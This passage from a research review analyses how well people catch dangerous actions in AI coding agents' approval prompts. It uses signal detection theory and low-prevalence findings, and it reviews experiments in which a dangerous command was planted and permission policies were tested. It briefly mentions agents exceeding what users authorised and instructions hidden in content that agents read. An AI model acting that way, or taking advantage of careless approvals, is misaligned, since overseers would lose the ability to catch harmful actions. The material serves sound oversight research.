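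Practice also affects the two tasks differently. Entering a password only requires recalling the same one each time, so habit makes people faster and more reliable. The right answer to an approval prompt depends on what the action would do, but it is nearly always yes. A developer who approves out of habit will be right 999 times in 1,000 without learning which folder BUILD_DIR stands for.

Suppose a password takes 8 seconds to type, and distraction lowers the chance of typing it correctly from 95% to 80%. The average login then takes 8 ÷ 0.80 = 10 seconds instead of 8 ÷ 0.95 = 8.4. The user loses 1.6 seconds, and security is unaffected. Suppose the same distraction makes the developer spend 1 second on a prompt instead of 8. They return to the email 7 seconds sooner, and the agent waits less. The catch rate could fall from 90% to 10%, but a researcher who recorded only speed and satisfaction,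 as Glass and colleagues did in the kiosk test, would see an improvement.

Some password tasks do require judgement, so they resemble approvals more than routine logins do. Someone who types the correct password into a fake login page makes an error that nothing on the screen reveals, and someone choosing a new password can cut corners, as the interrupted students did in *When Training Gets Trumped*. Password experiments remain useful for estimating how a prompt affects the email, but research on phishing and on searching for rare objects is a better guide to the decision about the deletion.

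### Sensitivity and criterion

A user can approve harmful actions because they can't tell them from legitimate ones, or because they are reluctant to refuse anything. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two causes. It assumes that each prompt gives the user an impression of how dangerous the action is. Harmful actions seem more dangerous on average, but some seem less dangerous than some legitimate ones. The user refuses whenever the impression exceeds a cut-off called the criterion.

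Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of harmful and legitimate actions, in standard deviations. Researchers calculate both quantities from the catch rate and the false refusal rate:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false refusal rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. As *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains, the simple version assumes that both kinds of impression vary equally, and people can move the criterion when the payoffs change. A criterion of 0 is neutral, and a higher one means more reluctance to refuse. Some invented examples:

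| User | Catch rate | False refusal rate | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and undistracted | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Less able to tell actions apart | 72% | 18% | 1.50 | 0.18 |
| More reluctant to refuse | 60% | 0.4% | 2.93 | 1.21 |
| Refuses 1% at random | 1% | 1% | 0 | 2.33 |

Interference could plausibly lower d′, because a developer who can't recall the instruction they gave or the project's settings has less information to distinguish a harmful deletion from a routine one. Learning that harmful requests are rare should mainly raise the criterion, so the developer would need stronger evidence of harm before rejecting a request.

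In Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' first experiment, highlighting the software publisher and adding a 5-second delay raised d′ from about 0.05 to 0.75. In their second, the 10-second delay on the permission request left d′ almost unchanged (0.15 and 0.17) but lowered the criterion from 0.10 to −0.79.

The same calculation shows that Jenkins and colleagues' scanner experiment, one of the best on interference and security decisions, doesn't establish that interference lowers sensitivity. If half the warnings were malicious, the published error rates fit two explanations. Holding a code in memory could have lowered d′ from about 2.9 to 1.5 with a neutral criterion, or it could have left d′ at 2.9 and raised the criterion from 0 to about 1.3.

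Phishing research examines a similar problem. In two online experiments reported in *Phishing detection in multitasking contexts*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that people detected phishing less accurately when their primary task placed a heavier load on memory. A reminder to watch for phishing offset part of the loss, as the researchers had predicted from memory-for-goals theory. Parker (2025) reports in *Multitasking Raises Risk of Phishing, UAlbany Study Finds* that nearly 1,000 people took part and that a warning as short as "Be cautious, some messages may be phishing attempts" helped.

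This is encouraging for showing users their original instruction. But a general warning could work by lowering the criterion, whereas an instruction such as "find out why the tests fail" would have to help the developer recognise that a particular deletion isn't part of the task. The reminder also helped more with emails that promised rewards than with threatening ones, which people already treated with suspicion.

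Russello and Lottridge (2024) gave 26 people 30 minutes to manage 45 emails, four of which were phishing. Under a high workload, people spent half as much time reading, but workload had no main effect on whether they fell for the phishing emails. Perhaps they skipped text that didn't matter. But with so few people and only four phishing emails each, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

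### When harmful requests are rare

When people search for rare objects, they miss a larger share of them, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports this effect in 141 people, who found 58% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, but only 40% when a tenth did. False alarms fell from 2% to 0.4%. Calculated from those averages, d′, which measures how well people tell targets from other objects, was about the same in both conditions (2.3 and 2.4). The criterion, which measures how much evidence they need before reporting a target, rose from 0.9 to 1.5.

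*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Lower prevalence shifted the criterion by 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity changed by 0.13, which is small enough to be chance. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, possibly because journals are more likely to publish striking results, so the true average may be lower. Most of the evidence comes from tasks in which 2% to 5% of displays contained a target. Few experiments went below 1%, where prompts from a coding agent would probably fall.

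The effect also occurs in tasks other than picking shapes out of a display. In *You shall not pass*, people checking identity cards were more willing to accept a card when fakes were rare, with no measurable change in d′. *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison* describes a similar bias when most pairs of fingerprints matched, and forensic trainees were as biased as novices. A developer's technical skill therefore may not prevent this bias.

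Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists in their ordinary work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in ordinary work than in the session. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, but the result is evidence that the low-prevalence effect also occurs outside the laboratory.

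Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted by almost one standard deviation more when people learned after each answer whether it was right. In some tasks, such as spotting road hazards, the shift appeared only with this feedback. Without feedback, people who sort ambiguous items can shift in the opposite direction, counting more borderline cases as targets when real targets become rare.

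Users aren't told whether each approval was correct, but after nearly every one the agent carries on and the work gets done, which looks like confirmation. A harmful action often looks the same at first, so even approving one by mistake can strengthen the habit. If this works like feedback in the search experiments, users should show a large shift toward approving.

The evidence from phishing is less consistent. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave each person 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. But each person in that group saw only three attacks, and Kaspersky gives the total sample as 33 students. If the three groups were equal in size, the main result is based on about 33 attacks, three for each of 11 people.

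*So Many Phish, So Little Time* (Sarno and Neider, 2021) also found worse detection when phishing was rare, but d′ fell, which doesn't match the usual pattern in visual search. Participants were overconfident and performed near chance throughout, so they had little sensitivity to lose. *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection* (Wei, 2023) used real emails, and more of them, and found no significant difference in sensitivity, criterion or misses between 1%, 3%, 5% and 20% phishing. The visual search findings make a prevalence effect on approvals likely, but these phishing studies are too small and their results too mixed to estimate how large it would be for decisions that involve reading.

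Some of the shift in criterion is sensible. If legitimate requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, a slightly odd command is probably legitimate. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes a model in which the best criterion depends on how common targets are, what each outcome costs and how similar targets are to other items. Let *p* be the prevalence, *L* the loss from approving a harmful action and *F* the cost of refusing a legitimate one. In the simple version of signal detection theory,

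best criterion = ln[(1 − *p*) × *F* / (*p* × *L*)] / d′

Suppose *p* is 1 in 1,000, a harmful approval costs the user two hours (7,200 seconds) and a mistaken refusal costs one minute. The numerator is then 2.12. The table shows what happens if interference lowers d′ from 2.93 to 1.50 and the user adjusts the criterion to suit:

| | d′ = 2.93 | d′ = 1.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Best criterion | 0.72 | 1.41 |
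| Catch rate | 77% | 25% |
| False refusal rate | 1.4% | 1.5% |

The catch rate falls by two thirds, while the false refusal rate barely moves and the approval rate changes by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A user whose judgement is unreliable does best to rely on the high odds that a request is legitimate, so the effects of interference and the rarity of bad requests compound each other. Real users don't calculate an ideal criterion, and people often shift theirs too little. But if they shift it even roughly this way, a company could not detect the drop in the catch rate from its approval rates.

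### Whether a prompt is worth reading

Signal detection theory takes for granted that the person has looked at the command. They can also decide not to. Reading pays only if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *R*

where *q* is the chance that someone who reads a harmful request notices the harm, and *R* is the cost of reading. This ignores mistaken refusals and assumes that a user who doesn't read approves.

As before, one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and approving a harmful one loses the user 7,200 seconds. If reading a prompt takes 8 seconds and reveals the harm half the time, reading saves an expected 1/1,000 × 1/2 × 7,200 = 3.6 seconds, so it isn't worth the time. Over 1,000 prompts, a user who reads everything spends 8,000 seconds to save an average of 3,600. A user who approves everything unread saves about 73 minutes on average by comparison, even after counting the time lost to harmful approvals.

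Whether reading the request is worthwhile depends heavily on how much time a harmful approval would waste. The break-even point is 16,000 seconds, or about four and a half hours. If the deletion would destroy two eight-hour days of work, reading saves 28.8 seconds on average and is clearly worthwhile. If a backup can restore the folder in ten minutes, reading saves an average of 0.3 seconds, which is too little to justify the time spent reading.

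It also matters who bears the loss. Suppose the developer loses two hours to the deletion and their colleagues lose another 40. Reading each prompt is then worth 75.6 seconds to the company but still only 3.6 to the developer. The company would want the developer to read every command carefully, even though the developer would have a good reason not to.

Dual-task models could supply *R* and *q* in the inequality, but they contain nothing from which to predict *p* or *L*. If a check makes the developer lose their place in the email, *R* might rise from 8 seconds to 12. If they are trying to remember an order number, *q* might fall from a half to a quarter. Reading would then be worthwhile only for losses above 48,000 seconds, three times the earlier threshold. So interference can cause rubber-stamping even in someone who chooses sensibly, because it makes a check take longer and makes it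 less useful.

Users don't have to treat every prompt alike, which weakens the case for approving everything unread. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 commands delete files and the harmful one is always among them. A one-second glance at each prompt and an 8-second check of the 20 deletions would take 1,160 seconds in total and still save 3,600. This works only if dangerous commands look different from routine ones, and sending code to the wrong repository could look exactly like sending it to the right one.

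Automation can make reading more or less worthwhile, depending on which requests it removes. If standing rules approve 900 of the harmless requests, prevalence among the rest rises to 1 in 100 and reading is worth 36 seconds. If instead an automatic filter blocks nine out of ten harmful requests and leaves the harmless ones, prevalence falls to about 1 in 10,000 and reading is worth 0.36 seconds. Sawyer and Hancock use the term "prevalence paradox" for this second problem, in which people become more likely to miss the remaining attacks as automation stops more of them.

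Companies could also plant harmless test prompts that the user should refuse. With the original figures and one test in every 100 prompts, the penalty for missing a test would have to reach about 15 minutes before reading the prompts saved the user time. Smaller penalties might still work by changing what users expect to see, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss rare targets, as stubborn. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases improved sensitivity no more than having two people read each scan did.

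### Is skipping the check rational?

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, used similar reasoning to defend people who ignore security advice. He argued that advice does more harm than good unless the burden of following it is smaller than the reduction in risk multiplied by the harm. If an attack affects 1% of users a year and each victim loses 10 hours, a precaution that prevents it completely is worth at most 0.98 seconds of each user's time per day.

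Herley's most extreme example was the browser warning about a problem with a website's security certificate. He found no evidence that such a warning had ever prevented harm, so he treated practically all of them as false alarms. He also argued that security experts talk about worst-case harm, while users respond to average harm. With 0.37% of users falling for phishing each year, the harm to a victim was about 270 times the average harm per user.

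Approvals differ from his examples in ways that favour checking. Banks generally refunded victims of online fraud, but they can't restore a deleted folder. Averages are also a poor guide to losses that someone can't recover from. A developer might reasonably spend 8 seconds to avoid a 1 in 2,000 chance of ruining their business, just as people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average. Attacks could also become more common if attackers learned that users approve everything, since they would have more reason to hide malicious instructions where agents will read them.

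A more basic objection is that people may not weigh the consequences at all. Sarno and Neider's participants were confident even though they performed near chance, so they would have badly overestimated *q*. *Many Phish in the C* (2018) proposes that people switch between careful deliberation and other ways of choosing, depending partly on cues in the email. On this view, a prompt that seems urgent could stop the developer from deliberating carefully.

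The effort of reading can't fully explain careless approvals if a new layout alone keeps people more careful, as it did in the phone-permission experiment. Most laboratory studies can't address the question, though, because they leave out the loss, *L*, and if *L* is close to zero, even a perfectly attentive participant has no reason to read. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) point out that ignoring a security dialog had barely any negative effect on participants in earlier experiments.

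### A limited budget for checking

The inequality treats each prompt separately, as if the fiftieth of the day were as easy to read as the first. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) took a broader view in *The Compliance Budget*. They asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or didn't follow security policies, and found that the decisions depended on the personal burdens and benefits of complying. They concluded that people comply up to a threshold, after which compliance declines, so organisations should save employees' effort for the measures that matter most.

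A simple way to add this to the inequality is to give each second more weight as the budget runs out. Suppose a harmful approval would lose the developer 24,000 seconds, so that reading the prompt is worth 12 seconds. Reading takes 8 seconds, so in the morning the developer reads. By late afternoon, after a password reset, a training video and 40 prompts, each second might count double. The 8 seconds then count as 16, and the developer skips reading even though the danger hasn't changed.

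Habituation also predicts a decline, but it spreads to things that look alike, whereas any security demand uses up some of the budget. If the budget explanation is right, a tedious security training video should make people check approval prompts less, even if it looks nothing like them. An experimenter could test this by showing some people the video and others an equally dull film about something else.

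The evidence for a budget comes mainly from what employees said about their own behaviour. *Comply or die is dead* draws on a larger set of 126 interviews and also describes a conflict between security and productive work. Such interviews make the conflict believable, but they can't measure how large anyone's budget is or show whether it refills overnight. Without that information, we can use the budget to explain a decline in checking after it happens, but not to predict when it will.

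If attention is limited, the maker of one product can use up attention that people need for another. Böhme and Grossklags (2011) argue in *The security cost of cheap user interaction* that every false alarm or unnecessary prompt leaves the user less attention for everything else. Suppose one extra prompt lowers the chance of noticing harm in each of 50 others by half a percentage point. At the original prevalence (1/1,000) and loss (7,200 seconds), the expected loss is 50 × 1/1,000 × 0.005 × 7,200 = 1.8 seconds, which is half of what the extra prompt could save before subtracting the time spent reading it. The software maker that shows the prompt doesn't bear this loss, and may benefit if the user takes the blame for a bad approval.

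Böhme and Grossklags discuss a tax on the use of attention as one remedy. Such a tax would be hard to apply to agents' prompts, because often nobody knows whether a prompt was unnecessary until someone has checked the action. People's attention may also not be fixed, since they can concentrate harder when the stakes are high. A company can use the idea internally without settling either point. It can require each team that wants to add a prompt to show that the prompt catches enough harm to justify the attention it takes from other prompts.

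### Approving a login on a phone

Some services combine authentication with approval by sending a notification to the user's phone after they enter a password. The notification asks whether they are trying to log in, and they tap to approve or refuse. It serves the same purpose as a password, but responding to it is much more like answering an approval prompt, because it takes one tap, the right answer is nearly always yes, and a mistaken approval lets a stranger in without any sign of an error.

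Approving a request is an excellent way to log in by the usual measures. The closest method that Subils and colleagues tested was coauthentication, which was also the fastest. They left it out of their success rates because it could not fail under their test conditions. But they never sent the students a login request from an impostor, so they couldn't have identified a student who would approve any request.

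A login request is usually easier to judge than an agent's command. The person only has to remember whether they just tried to log in, and if they didn't, the request should stand out. Mistakes are more likely when an attacker's request arrives during a real login, which lowers d′ because the two requests look alike. They are also more likely when an attacker who has the password keeps sending requests. Refusing then becomes more of a burden, and the person may eventually approve a request they know is suspicious, just to stop the interruptions.

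Some services therefore show a number on the login screen and ask the person to enter it on the phone. This restores much of what makes a password safe under pressure, because the person can't skip the effort and the computer rejects a wrong answer. Someone who isn't logging in has no number to enter, unless the attacker supplies one and persuades them to use it.

An agent could use a similar check for its riskiest actions. Before running `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"`, it could ask the developer to type the name of the folder they expect to delete, and refuse to continue if the name doesn't match. Unlike retyping the command, this requires the developer to know which folder the variable refers to. The check would slow down legitimate deletions, and it would fail if the developer copied the name from elsewhere on the screen. It also works only when the danger depends on one fact that the computer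 can verify, so it couldn't be used to decide whether a customer should receive a particular email.

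## Controlled experiments on approving agents' actions

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each got one clearly dangerous command among a coding agent's ordinary approval prompts. 143 testers refused it, a catch rate of 13.6%. Sampling error is small (the 95% interval runs from about 11.5% to 15.7%), so any doubts about the figure are about the study's design.

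### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

Automatic review blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic reports that it blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that it allowed. The other two numbers in this table follow from the totals:

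| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic review blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automatic review allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the automatic review model blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. The commands the model missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. If the testers had also checked every command the model allowed, the catch rate would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People who knew they were the last check might have read more carefully, but the study didn't test that.

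Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, a fall of 1.36 in log odds. The equation that Vance and colleagues fitted to phone permission warnings with a fixed layout predicts a fall of 1.35 over 50 warnings. The match is probably partly luck, since "early" doesn't mean the very first prompt and "50 or more" could mean 150.

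However, the phone users began by refusing 87% of risky apps, while the testers began at 17%. If every tester had refused the command at that initial rate, about 179 would have refused it instead of 143. The decline during the session therefore accounts for only about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. Testers may have brought habits from earlier work with coding agents, but earlier prompts in the session can't be the main reason they approved the command.

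Even the decline is uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the position of the dangerous command. Suppose half the testers read carefully and catch 30% of dangerous commands, while the rest click quickly and catch 3%, and nobody changes during the session. The average catch rate would start at about 17%. The fast clickers get through more prompts, so they could make up most of the testers who reach the fiftieth. If they made up 93%, the catch rate at that point would be about 5% without anyone getting tired. Random positions wouldn't fully solve this if careful testers ran out of time before reaching the later prompts, so everyone would also have to answer the same number of prompts.

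### Nothing of their own to lose

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code, so they had little to lose by approving. A developer whose real files were at risk would probably be more careful. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more cautious than usual. These two biases don't necessarily cancel out, but the measured catch rate was 13.6%, so the real rate would be reassuring only if the study understated it by a lot.

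Anthropic also had an interest in the result. The article announced that automatic review would become the default in Claude Code, and customers get more value from a product that can run for hours without stopping. The article doesn't list the dangerous commands or say who chose them. If they came from the categories that Anthropic had built its reviewer to block, the 89% would overstate the reviewer's performance. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepted that automatic review is better than constantly asking people for approval, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted independent confirmation of separate results on malicious instructions hidden in content the agent reads.

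The company's interest gives more reason to doubt the size of the gap between people and the model than to doubt that people did badly. In March, Anthropic had been more cautious about the comparison. An earlier version of automatic review missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In these misses, the model had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. Anthropic called switching to automatic review "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully.

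### The missing false refusal rate

Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused legitimate commands, so the catch rate alone can't show how well they told these apart from commands they should have refused.

In production, Claude Code users refuse 3% of prompts. Borrowing that figure as the false refusal rate gives a rough value for sensitivity, d′:

d′ = z(13.6%) − z(3%) = −1.10 + 1.88 = 0.78

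This is only an illustration. The 3% comes from different people working on their own projects, and they may refuse a safe command because they would rather do the job another way. The testers had less reason to be particular. The result depends heavily on the rate we assume:

| Assumed false refusal rate | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.78 | 1.99 |
| 1% | 1.23 | 1.71 |
| 3% | 0.78 | 1.49 |
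| 10% | 0.18 | 1.19 |

The testers could have been fairly good at recognising danger but extremely reluctant to refuse anything, or they could have been almost unable to recognise it. Better explanations of commands would help more in the second case.

A third possibility, which d′ doesn't describe well, is that perhaps 15% of testers read the prompts and caught 90% of the dangerous commands, while the other 85% never looked. That would also produce a catch rate of about 13.5%. With one dangerous command per person, we can't distinguish a small group of careful testers from a large group who were each careful occasionally. Planting several dangerous commands per session would help, but planting many would make harmful requests less rare and might put people on their guard.

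The figures for automatic review are a little more complete. In March, the full system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions taken by Anthropic employees' agents. Combined with the 89% catch rate from August, that gives a d′ of about 3.9. This figure is also rough, because the two rates come from different commands and probably different versions of the reviewer. Still, the model clearly wasn't catching dangerous commands just by blocking everything.

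### Eighteen requests in a simulated day

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured both kinds of error. Its 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant as it sorted email, arranged a trip to the airport and tidied up afterwards. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were needed for the tasks and 7 went beyond them. For example, the tasks required booking a $35 ride to the airport, but not buying a $25 lounge pass or looking through the user's bank transactions.

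One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, automatic review approved 8 of the required actions and passed the other 10 actions, including all 7 unauthorised ones, to the person. The third group first chose a standing rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They could allow such actions, be asked each time or never allow them. The five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

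| | Every action prompted | Automatic review first | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts for unauthorised actions | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Average time per prompt | 7.9 s | 12.0 s | 9.0 s |
| Unauthorised actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| All unauthorised actions that ran | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

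The people who answered every prompt refused 59.6% of the unauthorised actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones, a false refusal rate of 5.9%. Their sensitivity was therefore

d′ = z(59.6%) − z(5.9%) = 0.24 + 1.56 = 1.81

with a criterion of 0.66. These people weren't rubber-stamping. They approved the ride far more readily than the lounge pass, even though both were small purchases related to the trip.

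Some of their "misses" may not have been mistakes either. Thirty of the 34 allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would welcome. Without that action, the group's catch rate rises to 67.6% and its d′ to about 2.0. Yan had told participants beforehand that there were no right or wrong answers, so those who approved $12 of travel insurance may have read the request and liked the idea. People would be less likely to disagree about a command that deletes the wrong folder.

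### Fewer prompts, more approvals

The group with 18 prompts approved the smallest share of unauthorised actions, though it should have approved the largest if the number of prompts determines how well people check. The people with written rules answered about 11 prompts each and approved two thirds of the unauthorised actions they saw. They approved each of the seven unauthorised actions more often than either other group did.

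The rarity of bad requests doesn't explain the result either. Unauthorised actions made up a larger share of the prompts in the rules group than in the group prompted for every action, and the low-prevalence effect predicts that people refuse more readily when bad requests are common. Haste doesn't explain it, since the rules group spent about a second longer on each prompt, perhaps because the five actions that ran automatically included easy ones such as searching the inbox.

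This is evidence against the idea that reducing the number of prompts is enough to restore careful checking. It is only weak evidence against fatigue over longer periods, because the whole study took about 11 minutes and even the busiest group answered fewer prompts than a coding agent might generate in an afternoon.

Selection also biases the comparison of approval rates. People in the rules group saw an action only if they had chosen "ask" for its category. Their "never" rules blocked 31 unauthorised actions, and their "allow" rules let 15 through. Someone who distrusts any agent with private messages would set a "never" rule and get no prompt about them, so that likely refusal is missing from the rules group's 66.8% approval rate. In the group that saw every action, the same kind of person would have to refuse at the prompt, which would lower that group's approval rate.

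Counting every unauthorised action, prompted or not, avoids this problem. In the rules group, 148 of 245 ran (60.4%), which still leaves a gap of 20 percentage points between the groups. Selection at the prompts therefore can't explain most of the difference between the two permission systems. But because of that selection, we can't conclude that writing rules made people approve prompts more readily.

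Yan first assigned people to groups at random, then recruited more people only for the rules group, which also complicates the comparison. Among people recruited before that change, the rules group blocked unauthorised actions at a rate 25 percentage points lower than the group that saw everything (95% interval 10 to 40), but the rules group had only 16 people at that point.

Of the 140 rules people wrote, 114 were "ask" rules, so they had settled very little in advance. Writing the rules may still have made people feel that they had already made the important decisions. People in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, including the group that blocked the fewest unauthorised actions. Yan compared the rules group's decisions with their answers to similar examples before the task. People approved 24 of the 56 unauthorised actions that matched an example they had answered with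 "never". They may have reconsidered when they saw the details, or they may have stopped consulting their own preferences.

To test this, a follow-up could pair people so that one writes rules and the other receives the same prompts in the same order without writing any. If the rule-writers still approved more, writing the rules would be a likely cause. For now, the result is a reason for caution about the "ask" option, because an "ask" rule protects users only if they check each prompt well.

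### Prompts that state the consequence

Reading an approval prompt carefully doesn't help if the prompt leaves out the information that would reveal the problem. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and the file name looks harmless. A person can spot the violation only by knowing the original restriction and how the agent made the file.

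The researchers tested four approval prompts on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each prompt. The simplest showed only a short description of the action. The second added the exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The last contained the same facts as the third, but organised them around the consequence, with a statement such as "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" directly above the buttons.

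Each person judged six harmful actions and six legitimate ones, for 960 decisions in total. In this table, accuracy is the share of all decisions that were correct, and workload is a self-rating out of 100. The last column is calculated from the two error rates.

| Prompt | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Accuracy | Median time | Workload | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 68.3% | 16.3 s | 27.3 | 1.26 |
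| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 73.3% | 23.4 s | 31.6 | 1.45 |
| Instructions and log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 77.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 | 1.60 |
| Consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 80.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 | 1.77 |

People given more information became better at telling harmful actions from legitimate ones. They also became more willing to refuse, with the criterion falling from 0.75 to 0.19. The change in criterion had the larger effect on the catch rate. The lower criterion alone would have raised the catch rate from 45% to 67%, and the false refusal rate to 21%. Better sensitivity alone would have raised the catch rate to only 55%, but lowered the false refusal rate to 5%.

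Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The evidence for organising them around the consequence is weaker. After adjustment, the rate of harmful approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence prompt than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. People with the consequence prompt also answered about 5 seconds faster, although the interval only just excludes zero, and they got 81.7% of comprehension questions right, compared with 76.7% for people with the log.

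The consequence prompt didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such actions with each prompt. A single sentence may be too short to explain a chain like that, or 30 decisions may be too few to reveal an improvement.

These results don't settle whether reminding people of their own instructions restores a forgotten goal, as memory-for-goals theory suggests. The volunteers reviewed scenarios the researchers had written, so they had no goal of their own to forget. The third prompt also added the instructions and the log together, so their effects can't be separated. A direct test would have people give the agent an instruction, work on something else for ten minutes, and then answer a prompt that did or didn't repeat the instruction.

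The time these decisions took is another reason for caution. At a median of 33.2 seconds per prompt, someone who gets 50 prompts a day would spend almost 28 minutes on them. The consequence prompt took 16.9 seconds longer than the short description and raised the catch rate by about 31 percentage points. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the extra reading saves time on average only if a harmful approval would lose the user more than about 15 hours. Counting the extra false refusals would raise that threshold. The volunteers had a much better reason to read, since half of their requests were harmful. In ordinary work, many people would probably skip the explanation unless the agent showed it only for its riskiest actions.

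### Why the studies can't be ranked by interference

By these calculations, d′ was about 1.8 for Yan's every-action group and 0.8 for Anthropic's testers. The testers were busy with a coding study while Yan's participants only had to supervise, but the studies also differed in almost every other way, so the gap may not be due to interference.

Yan's participants read requests in plain language, such as "Read your recent bank transactions", while the testers saw shell commands. The testers saw one dangerous command in a long session, whereas 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's study were unauthorised. Rarity mainly raises the criterion, which is consistent with the testers' much higher estimated criterion (1.49, against 0.66 in Yan's study). The two groups also had different skills and probably different reasons to care about the outcome.

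The gap in sensitivity between the testers and Yan's group may not exist, because the calculation for the testers uses a borrowed false refusal rate. If the testers refused only about 1 legitimate command in 550, the two groups would be equally sensitive. People with no stake in the code could easily have refused that few.

Sensitivity also depends on how easy the legitimate actions are to recognise. In Yan's automatic-review group, the model had already approved the easiest required actions, leaving people to decide about moving an email to the trash, paying for the ride and deleting a duplicate itinerary. They refused about 11% of these, which gives a d′ of 1.3. Most of the difference from 1.8 comes from the higher false refusal rate, which could rise even if people judged each individual action as well as before. A company that compared d′ before and after introducing automatic review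 could therefore conclude that its users had become worse at judging actions when only the mix of actions had changed.

### Experiments with other work to do

In all three experiments, dealing with the agent was the main task. To measure interference, researchers would have to give people separate work and vary how demanding it is.

*Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to meeting the first requirement. Thirty people did mental arithmetic while an agent copied students' scores into a spreadsheet, with two deliberate errors in each column of 16. Each correct score earned participants 3 points, each error left in place lost them 12, and each correct sum earned them 1. The researchers compared an ordinary chat window, a small display with a written summary, and the Sidekick system, which added colours, screenshots and spoken summaries of the agent's work.

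People left an average of 2.51 errors in the spreadsheet with the chat window, 2.32 with the written summary and 1.31 with Sidekick. Judging by the session scores, about a fifth of the cells were still blank when time ran out, so some planted errors may never have appeared, and these counts can't be converted into catch rates. Still, Sidekick roughly halved the number of errors left, without significantly increasing how often people switched to the agent or how long they watched it.

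Their arithmetic scores did not differ significantly between the three interfaces, so a forecast of those scores would not have shown the improvement on the spreadsheet.

In pilot tests, people overlooked the agent's errors when the penalty was smaller than 12 points and avoided using the agent when it was larger. These were informal observations made while setting up the study, but they suggest that checking depended partly on the size of the penalty. Chang and colleagues paid everyone the same regardless of score, so points seem to have influenced how people divided their effort even with no money attached.

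*Sidekick* doesn't measure how load affects approvals, however. The arithmetic was equally hard with every interface, and people corrected errors after the agent made them instead of approving each action beforehand.

Other recent studies supply different parts of the missing experiment:

- Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people complete realistic tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate, with an agent that an attacker had manipulated. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. The agent was helping with the main task, so there was no competing work. Warnings worked best when they interrupted people and made the problem easy to verify.
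- *Offloading Score* (2026) varied time pressure. People with a short limit relied more on an AI tool (*p* = 0.018) and rejected less of its output. That is the pattern we would expect if pressure reduces checking, but fewer rejections don't amount to a lower catch rate unless the rejected output was bad. A short deadline also differs from a second task, because it leaves people nothing extra to remember.
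- Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people working with an agent submitted wrong results in 16 of 31 completed attempts, including 10 of 12 on one task. The participants expected to do other things while such agents ran, but the researchers did not vary competing work.
- In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), people looked for an agent's errors at checkpoints, and in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people watched recordings of an agent and approved its actions by letting the video play. In both, monitoring the agent was the task.

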